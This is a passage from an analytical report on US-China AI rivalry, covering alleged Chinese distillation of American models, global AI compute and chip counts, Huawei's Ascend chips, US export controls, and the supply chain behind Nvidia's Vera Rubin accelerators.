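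L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each successive token of the teacher's answer. The developer repeats this for hundreds of thousands or millions of prompts. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which gives the developer a signal for further training.

Distillation can transfer whatever the teacher model's answers reveal, such as ways of reasoning through a problem, writing code or using tools. It does not transfer the teacher's parameters, and the student model needs broad training of its own before it can learn much from difficult answers. The developer still needs chips to train the student and serve its users. McGuire estimates that distillation can replace a significant part of the training process at almost no cost, but never all of it.

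American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model against its terms of use.

### The evidence against Chinese developers

The most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests. They say that resellers disguised where requests came from and that teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

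Account records could be strong evidence, because an American developer can see the prompts and link them to payments and network addresses. But the advisory leaves out the records, so outsiders cannot check the agencies' conclusions. Some details are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, yet R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download without a false account.

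Even complete records would not show how much the copied data helped. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used in a full training run, but a small set of good reasoning examples can matter a great deal late in training. Testing the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core" of the companies' strategy would require training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results.

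The models' own behaviour provides weaker evidence. Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and McGuire adds that its language closely resembles Claude Fable's. This suggests that Kimi K3's training data included text from Claude. It does not show how the text got there, since people post Claude's answers online and a developer could collect them without opening an account.

The White House made its own accusations in April and July 2026 but did not publish records that would show whether they were true. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the president's science adviser said on 22 July that Moonshot "may have" operated a covert platform for distillation. McGuire, describing White House statements that month, reports the use of illicitly obtained data as established fact. The November House report draws on the agencies' advisory, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

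DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "self-reliance". According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a state newspaper report by Chen and Li (2026), the commerce ministry also called them groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use themselves. This defence does not address the alleged false accounts.

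### Does the American lead still matter?

One reading of this evidence is that cheap open models are winning the market while the United States keeps a lead that few customers need. Most corporate AI work does not require the smartest model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and companies can save premium models for their hardest problems. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) adds that wide use could itself become an advantage, even if American models still score higher on benchmarks, because factories and robots that run open models generate data that developers can use to improve the models.

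Spending in 2026 counts against this view. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69% of what companies worldwide spent on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier. Total spending grew from $33 billion to an annual rate of $177 billion over the same period, so the three companies' revenue from it rose about sevenfold. Many customers evidently still find the best models worth their price.

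Others argue that the lead will hold because Chinese developers depend on American models and chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." McGuire bases his argument on chips, because Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and American firms make almost all the cloud chips that can run it. In April the House Select Committee on China had also linked China's weaker models to its dependence on foreign cloud computing.

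A developer that distills other models need not stay permanently behind, because it can add its own research to what it copies. Not all Chinese developers rely on American chips, either. The food delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Heavy use does not show that the model was close to the frontier.

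The two readings are compatible, since Chinese developers could take over routine work while still relying on American technology. If the American lead is losing its value, sales figures should show American developers cutting prices sharply or their revenue stalling as customers move routine work elsewhere. Open models' share of spending is a poor guide, because customers who switch to a cheaper model also spend less. Spending on OpenRouter has grown more slowly than token use since early October, which is one early sign in favour of the cheap models.

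Analysts could test how much Chinese models depend on American ones by watching how far they lag in capability after American companies block users suspected of distilling their models. If the lag grows over the next few Chinese releases, copying was probably important, though tighter chip controls in the same months could have a similar effect. If a model trained only on Chinese chips matched Kimi K3 in independent tests, that would be strong evidence that China can keep up without American hardware.

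## Counts of AI chips, data centres and spending

Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and more than 90% of the total came from American-designed chips. The share located in the United States is less certain. Ownership, location and design each give a different kind of control. A chip's owner decides who may rent it, while the country where it is located can cut off its power or seize it. American export rules can apply to an American-designed chip in any country.

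### Who owns, designs and hosts the world's AI compute

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76. The world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents*. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace has held, the total will be near 50 million by the end of 2026.

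**Ownership.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own the 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The full American share is higher because this figure excludes companies such as SpaceX and Tesla. Epoch AI starts from estimates of chip sales, then assigns the chips to buyers using company filings, analysts' research and press reports. It labels chips it cannot assign "Other". It attributes ownership without strict legal criteria, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

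American owners do not always use their chips for American models. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that this infrastructure also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Even if all of them were as fast as the 910C, they would amount to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 8% of the world total in January. That figure overstates Huawei's share, because the 910B is slower and the world total had grown by March, but it also leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

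The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. At recent growth rates, the chips in existence at the end of 2024 would make up only about a tenth of those in use two years later. The estimate is therefore a weak guide to where chips are now, especially as American companies also build data centres abroad.

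More recent estimates compare only the United States and China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts it at roughly seven to one. These ratios depend on whether China's total includes chips that its companies smuggle in or rent overseas, and few outsiders can see either.

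### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images can be used to check sales figures, because AI chips give off a lot of heat and their cooling equipment is visible from above. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used this method on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They excluded buildings with few cooling towers, because those buildings were unlikely to hold AI chips. They estimated from the size and number of cooling units on the other four buildings that the four could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and water vapour suggested that three of the four were running.

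The remaining steps convert power into compute. Only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied, so the three working buildings draw an estimated 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip takes four months to go from sale to use. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs provide

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000

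The 910Bs bring Horinger's total to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 1.1 million, or 14 times as many.

The estimate for Horinger has a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the true share could be from 3% to 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth building will start operating in late December and raise the total to 104,000. A fifth, due in early 2028, would bring it to 141,000.

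Horinger is still large enough to train a frontier model. At peak speed, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 36 days, while Colossus 2 could do so in under three days. The larger site lets its owner run many more experiments, or serve many more users, in the same time.

Horinger also uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. The world's AI chips average roughly 0.7 kilowatts, based on totals that The Decoder reports. China has abundant electricity, so this inefficiency may limit Huawei less than it would an American company.

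### American chip designers and their software

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. AMD sells competing chips, while Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Google has about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of that comes from its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other large cloud companies, including Amazon with its Trainium chips, still rely mostly on Nvidia.

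Nvidia's advantage also comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to control its chips. Software divides a task among thousands of processors and schedules work to keep them busy while data moves between them. According to Epoch AI, changing the software that runs a model can alter the model's speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. Frontier developers report problems as they push Nvidia's chips to their limits, and Nvidia uses what it learns to improve both CUDA and its next chips. A rival has to attract a comparable group of demanding users as well as build a comparable chip.

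### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR uses slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory, which matters more when the model writes its answer one token at a time. Epoch AI's estimates show how it compares with Nvidia's B300, and how the two companies' total output compares:

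| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second, 950DT and B300 | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth, same chips | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Assumed price, same chips | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI chips in 2026, all models | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in 2026, H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has about 15% as much computing power. The total computing power of the chips it makes is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's error ranges. Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend, but the two chips cost the same per unit of memory bandwidth. The Ascend is therefore more competitive in tasks that depend on memory speed.

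Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes it slower than Huawei's 910C. Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, whose process is less mature. Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

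High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production even more. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will supply only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. About half of the 1.5 million use ordinary memory, and most of the rest rely on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of compute would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that by September 2026 Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make.

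Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system shares connections that may become congested. Good software can keep most traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

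DeepSeek has had more success running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training them. When it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Such use could improve Huawei's software, as Nvidia's customers have improved CUDA.

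### Capital spending

Early in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on capital projects that year, according to Brookings. By October their plans had risen to as much as $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026): about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend just over $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. This is a tenth of the average for the four American companies.

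Spending is a less precise measure of compute than chip counts. The American totals include buildings, land and Amazon's warehouses, and part of the money goes to sites outside the United States. Higher memory prices raise spending without adding compute. Prices also differ between countries. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

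### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia had designed slower chips that fell just below them. In December 2024 it added controls on HBM. The following month it issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which would have required licences for chip exports to much of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

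BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then loosened the controls by allowing case-by-case review of sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has better memory. TIME cites an estimate that the rule could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s, about as much compute as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that access to computing over a network was not an export, so hardware controls did not apply to it (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

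A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice by requiring a licence to export AI chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's total is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger.

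Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that sellers now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though qualifying American companies there are exempt. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Days later, BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on its trade blacklist. The policy of considering H200 sales to China remains in place.

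The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, lists four of the related bills before Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would write controls on rented compute into law, making them harder for a later administration to reverse. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales to China. The MATCH Act mainly concerns chipmaking machines. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

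### Do the controls preserve the American lead?

Supporters of strict export controls argue that compute is the input China finds hardest to replace. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes this case, and DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng gave it some support in 2024 when he said "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Jensen Huang, who headed Nvidia until November 2026, argues that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner, while sales keep it dependent on American ones. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

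Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policy scenarios. In the looser scenario, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the stricter one, the US government enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200.

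| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given pace of Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead, but Huang argues that the policy changes the pace. If strict controls made Chinese production grow fast and loose controls kept its growth slow, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. But China is already pursuing self-reliance, and Rhodium expects it to continue whichever policy Washington chooses, so looser rules might not slow its chip industry much.

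Anthropic and Huang also disagree about which years matter most. Anthropic expects AI systems to help build their successors soon, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, so the gap in 2027 would matter most. Huang regards such self-improvement as another step in normal development, which makes the position in 2030 and beyond more important.

Huawei's recent growth cannot settle the dispute, because the Chinese government was supporting the country's chip industry before the controls began. Huawei's output after the HBM stockpile runs out will be better evidence. If Huawei keeps increasing production with Chinese memory well beyond Epoch AI's forecast, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters expect.

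## Who makes American-designed AI chips

Nvidia has no chip factories, so other companies, mostly in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, make its newest system, Vera Rubin. Each rack holds 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 Vera processors, which run ordinary software and feed data to the accelerators. Shipments began in August 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The system brought in $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue.

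In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia names its main foundries, memory suppliers and assemblers but does not say how much it buys from each. Most of the shares below are therefore analysts' estimates, and some steps have no reliable figure.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Realistic alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About three quarters together, 2024 | None for the newest processes |
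| Instruction set for the Vera processor | Arm (Britain) | Almost all smartphones, fewer servers | Processors from Intel and AMD |
| Fabrication at 3 nm | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 70% of all foundry revenue, 2025 | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | One another, after qualification |
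| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Largest supplier, no reliable figure | Intel, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) |
| Substrates | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron and Kinsus (Taiwan) | No reliable figure | One another |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan) | Most AI servers | The same companies' plants in North America |

The memory shares come from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) and add up to 101%, probably because of rounding.

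### Design software and the Arm licence

Nvidia's engineers describe what a chip should do, and design software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and checks it against the foundry's rules. The three leading suppliers of this software spend years adapting their tools to each new manufacturing process, which makes it hard for a newcomer to compete. Two of the suppliers are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, has its headquarters in Oregon. Other countries therefore depend on the United States for design software. In May 2025 the US government stopped the three companies from selling to China, and it let sales resume in July.

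Britain's Arm, which is majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank, licenses an instruction set, the list of basic operations that programs can use on a processor. Nvidia designs the Vera processor but uses Arm's instruction set so that existing Arm software runs on it. The Rubin accelerator does its main calculations without Arm's technology. Nvidia tried to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020 but gave up in 2022 after regulators objected.

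A licence creates a weaker dependence than a supply of parts. Nvidia already has Arm's specifications, so a dispute would threaten its future designs more than its current output. Nvidia could also pair its accelerators with processors from Intel or AMD, but it would lose some of the speed it gains by designing the two chips together.

### Why TSMC is hard to replace

Each Rubin accelerator contains two large processor dies, which TSMC makes in Taiwan on a 3 nm process. TSMC also makes AMD's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so switching to one of these American designers does not avoid TSMC. Its share of AI accelerators is therefore higher than its 70% share of foundry revenue, which also covers simpler chips. In 2022, according to Varadarajan and colleagues, Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips on processes newer than 10 nm, and South Korea had the other 31%.

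Nvidia cannot send the same design to a different foundry. Each foundry gives its customers a library of ready-made circuit blocks that fits only its own process, and rules on how close together wires and transistors can be. To move Rubin to Samsung or Intel, Nvidia would have to rebuild the layout from different blocks, test it again and order new masks, the plates whose patterns lithography machines project onto the wafer.

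The new foundry would then have to reach an acceptable yield. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

Y = e^(−A × D),

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose a phone chip measures 1 cm² and an accelerator die 8 cm². With 0.1 defects per cm², 90% of the phone chips and 45% of the accelerator dies have no defect. With 0.2, the shares fall to 82% and 20%. A foundry with twice as many defects can still make phone chips profitably, but it loses more than half of its good accelerator dies. Designers limit the damage by switching off faulty parts of a die and selling the rest.

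Engineers lower the defect rate by running wafers through the line, tracing each kind of fault and adjusting the machines. TSMC gets more practice than its rivals because it has more large orders. A new design can still have low yields there, and those on Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, reduced Nvidia's gross margin in the second quarter of its 2025 fiscal year.

Nvidia's release schedule also makes it hard to add a second foundry. Nvidia has had to wait more than 12 months for some supplies, and it now aims to introduce a new data centre system every year. By the time a second foundry was ready to make Rubin in volume, Nvidia would be moving to the next design. TSMC will probably make that one too. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports that Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, will use an improved TSMC 3 nm process. TrendForce's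 *NVIDIA May Offer First Look at Feynman at GTC 2026* cites Taiwanese press reports that link Feynman, planned for 2028, to TSMC's later A16 process.

### Samsung and Intel as alternatives

Samsung is already one of Nvidia's foundries and made Nvidia's main graphics chips of 2020. It earned about 7% of world foundry revenue in 2025, a tenth of TSMC's share. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to pay it $16.5 billion to make AI chips in Texas. Samsung also makes HBM and does advanced packaging, so it could in principle supply a complete accelerator. An American designer that switched to Samsung would depend less on Taiwan but more on South Korea, unless Samsung did the work in Texas.

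Intel is the only American company that could make leading-edge chips for others. Its newest process in production is 18A, and on 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced the first outside customer for it (Rojas (2026), *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). The customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. In risk production, a foundry tests whether a process is stable enough for large volumes. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the size of the order or the date of production, so 박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, considers it too early to judge how much revenue the order will bring.

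Caution is also warranted because a public commitment to a process can evidently come years before a firm order, or without one. In February 2024 Microsoft's chief executive said his company had chosen 18A for one of its own chips, yet Tan called the November 2026 customer the first.

Intel's next process, 14A, has attracted wider interest. Eight large designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon, are evaluating it, according to the investment bank Piper Sandler (TechSpot, *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm*, 2026). This is weak evidence of future orders, because an evaluation costs a designer little and gives it a bargaining position with TSMC. On 4 December, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that some customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity.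 Either would be stronger evidence and would give those customers a reason to make the process succeed.

### Three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory

Each Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Micron's HBM4 stack for Rubin holds 36 gigabytes in 12 memory dies. At that size, each accelerator needs eight stacks, or 96 dies, and a full rack needs almost 7,000 dies.

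Three companies make HBM in large quantities, but buyers cannot easily replace one supplier with another. Nvidia asked for much higher speeds than the industry standard so that Rubin could match the memory bandwidth of AMD's MI450. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the first Rubin chips to reach about 20 terabytes a second instead of the planned 22, and believed that Micron was effectively out of contention to supply them. But Micron says it began mass-producing HBM for Vera Rubin in the first quarter of 2026. Its statement does not include the number of stacks Nvidia has bought.

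SK Hynix, which led the market in the previous generation, also struggled. It had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, and delayed customer approval pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce analysis reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). SK Hynix moved some of its production lines to ordinary memory. A newcomer would probably need years, given that an experienced supplier can lose months on a new generation.

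Analysts agree that Samsung and SK Hynix together dominate HBM but disagree about which now leads. The brokerage Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. It used South Korean export statistics, matching each company to the provinces where it makes or packages HBM. Bernstein's growth rates imply that SK Hynix was only about 5% ahead in the second quarter, whereas the shares in the table put it about 50% ahead. These figures contradict each other, so any ranking of the two companies in 2026 is doubtful.

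Micron is American, but it makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, which limits the security it gives the United States. SK Hynix relies on TSMC to make the logic die at the bottom of each HBM4 stack, so a halt in Taiwanese chip production would also affect Korean memory.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. World DRAM revenue exceeded $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% in three months, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint Research figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) show that revenue rose 369% over a year while the amount of memory shipped grew by only about 4%, so most of the increase came from higher prices.

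The rise came more from DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, than from HBM. DDR revenue rose by 500%, while HBM revenue almost doubled. Counterpoint attributes much of the demand to AI agents, which need more ordinary processors alongside the accelerators. Each Vera processor has 1.5 terabytes of conventional DRAM, nearly three times as much as its predecessor. A Vera Rubin rack contains about 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM and 21 terabytes of HBM.

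The shortage raised Nvidia's costs and limited its growth. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and warned that gross margins would fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027. She expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the following fiscal year, although customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling. On those figures, Nvidia would leave about 15% of demand unmet. Nvidia has since raised its forecast. It has an interest in describing demand as strong, but it has also committed more of its own money to supply, raising its commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, according to Manufacturing Dive.

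TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise a further 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter (박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). About half of all purchases fall under long-term contracts that cap the price, which slows the increase. Counterpoint does not expect most of the large new fabs to open until 2028. No government had cut off supplies, and South Korea remained a close ally throughout, but a lack of capacity at friendly suppliers can still hold back American AI companies.

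### Why Arizona wafers still go abroad

TSMC joins Rubin's parts with a method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines mount the two processor dies and eight memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, and attach the interposer to a substrate. A mistake at this stage can ruin ten expensive working components. Customers therefore prefer a company that has already packaged millions of similar chips.

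CoWoS capacity is scarce. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that Nvidia alone would need about 60% of the world's supply in 2026. Packaging also restricts what Nvidia can design. According to early rumours, Rubin Ultra would combine four processor dies and 16 memory stacks in one package, but by April 2026 TrendForce was reporting that Nvidia would probably keep to two dies because of packaging constraints.

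TSMC's Arizona campus makes chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026). Its first fab uses a 4 nm process, which suits Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not its Rubin chips. TSMC plans to run the second fab at 3 nm, but was not due to start installing machines there until the last quarter of 2026 (Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

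Blackwell wafers made in Arizona still need CoWoS packaging, which TSMC does in Taiwan. Shipping them there normally makes commercial sense because wafers are so light and valuable that air freight adds little to their cost, while a new packaging line needs expensive machines, trained staff and enough orders to keep it busy. In a crisis, however, the Arizona fab could keep making dies that nobody nearby could package into accelerators.

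American packaging plants would remove this weakness. The completed Arizona campus will include advanced packaging facilities, according to the White House statement quoted in EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. In November 2026, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's method, EMIB, for chips it designs itself. EMIB embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of placing a full interposer under the chips. Designers have to choose between the two methods early, so EMIB is a better option for future chips than for Rubin.

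A packaging plant in the United States would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad. The number of accelerators that can be finished is limited by whichever is scarcest: processor dies, HBM stacks or packaging capacity. Expanding only one of these in the United States would add little to the number of accelerators the country could finish without Taiwan.

### Substrates and servers

The substrate is a small board, made of many layers of copper and insulating film, that connects the chip's tiny contacts to the wider ones on a circuit board. Accelerators need unusually large substrates, which tend to warp when they heat up, and this can break the connections above them. Ibiden of Japan is a leading supplier, and Nvidia also lists Taiwan's Kinsus and Unimicron among its partners for Vera Rubin. The Taiwanese companies reduce dependence on Ibiden, but they too buy most of their insulating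 film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

Server assembly involves the most companies and is the easiest step to move. Nvidia said in May 2026 that more than 350 factories in 30 countries contribute to Vera Rubin. It has 150 partners in Taiwan alone, where more than a million rack components come together from 25 factory sites. A rack costs around $7.8 million, according to an analysts' estimate cited by TrendForce, so an assembler needs a lot of working capital as well as skill in cooling and wiring. But Foxconn, Wistron and their competitors can repeat the work elsewhere within a year or two. They have been adding plants in Mexico and Texas, though the most difficult parts still come from the same places as before.

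### Does specialisation make the United States stronger or weaker?

Those who regard the dependence as a weakness can cite Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, which lists among the company's risks its small number of suppliers, their geographic concentration and geopolitical tension in the regions where they work. An event in Taiwan could cut off most of the United States' supply of new accelerators, even if every American company had done its job well.

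The opposing view is that American designers lead because they left manufacturing to others. Nvidia has about 42,000 employees, 31,000 of whom work in research and development, and it has never had to pay for a leading-edge fab. According to the company's results, its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was twice that of a year earlier, and it kept about 75 cents of every dollar after production costs. Most of the profit from this chain of allied factories goes to the American company that designs the chips.

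Huawei's experience supports this view. American rules cut it off from TSMC and most foreign HBM, and it produces only a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does. Isolation doesn't explain the whole gap, because Huawei was already behind when the rules took effect. Intel is a less clear case. It kept design and manufacturing together and fell behind Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing, but bad decisions may have mattered as much as its structure.

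Specialisation is a good explanation of how the United States got ahead, but it does not guarantee a safe supply. Taiwan and South Korea need American software, machines and customers, so neither has much reason to cut off exports deliberately, but a major earthquake or a Chinese blockade could still interrupt them. The risk also differs greatly between production steps. Nvidia could replace a server assembler fairly quickly and has three memory suppliers, but no other company could match the volumes from TSMC's leading-edge fabs and CoWoS lines within a year.

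Nvidia could pay for a second version of each design that Intel or Samsung could manufacture. It has little commercial reason to while AMD, Google and Amazon rely on the same Taiwanese fabs, because a disruption would hit its rivals just as hard. Each company can reasonably decide that a second supplier costs too much, even if the country would benefit from it. This is the strongest economic argument for spending public money on American fabs, provided that the money also pays for packaging.

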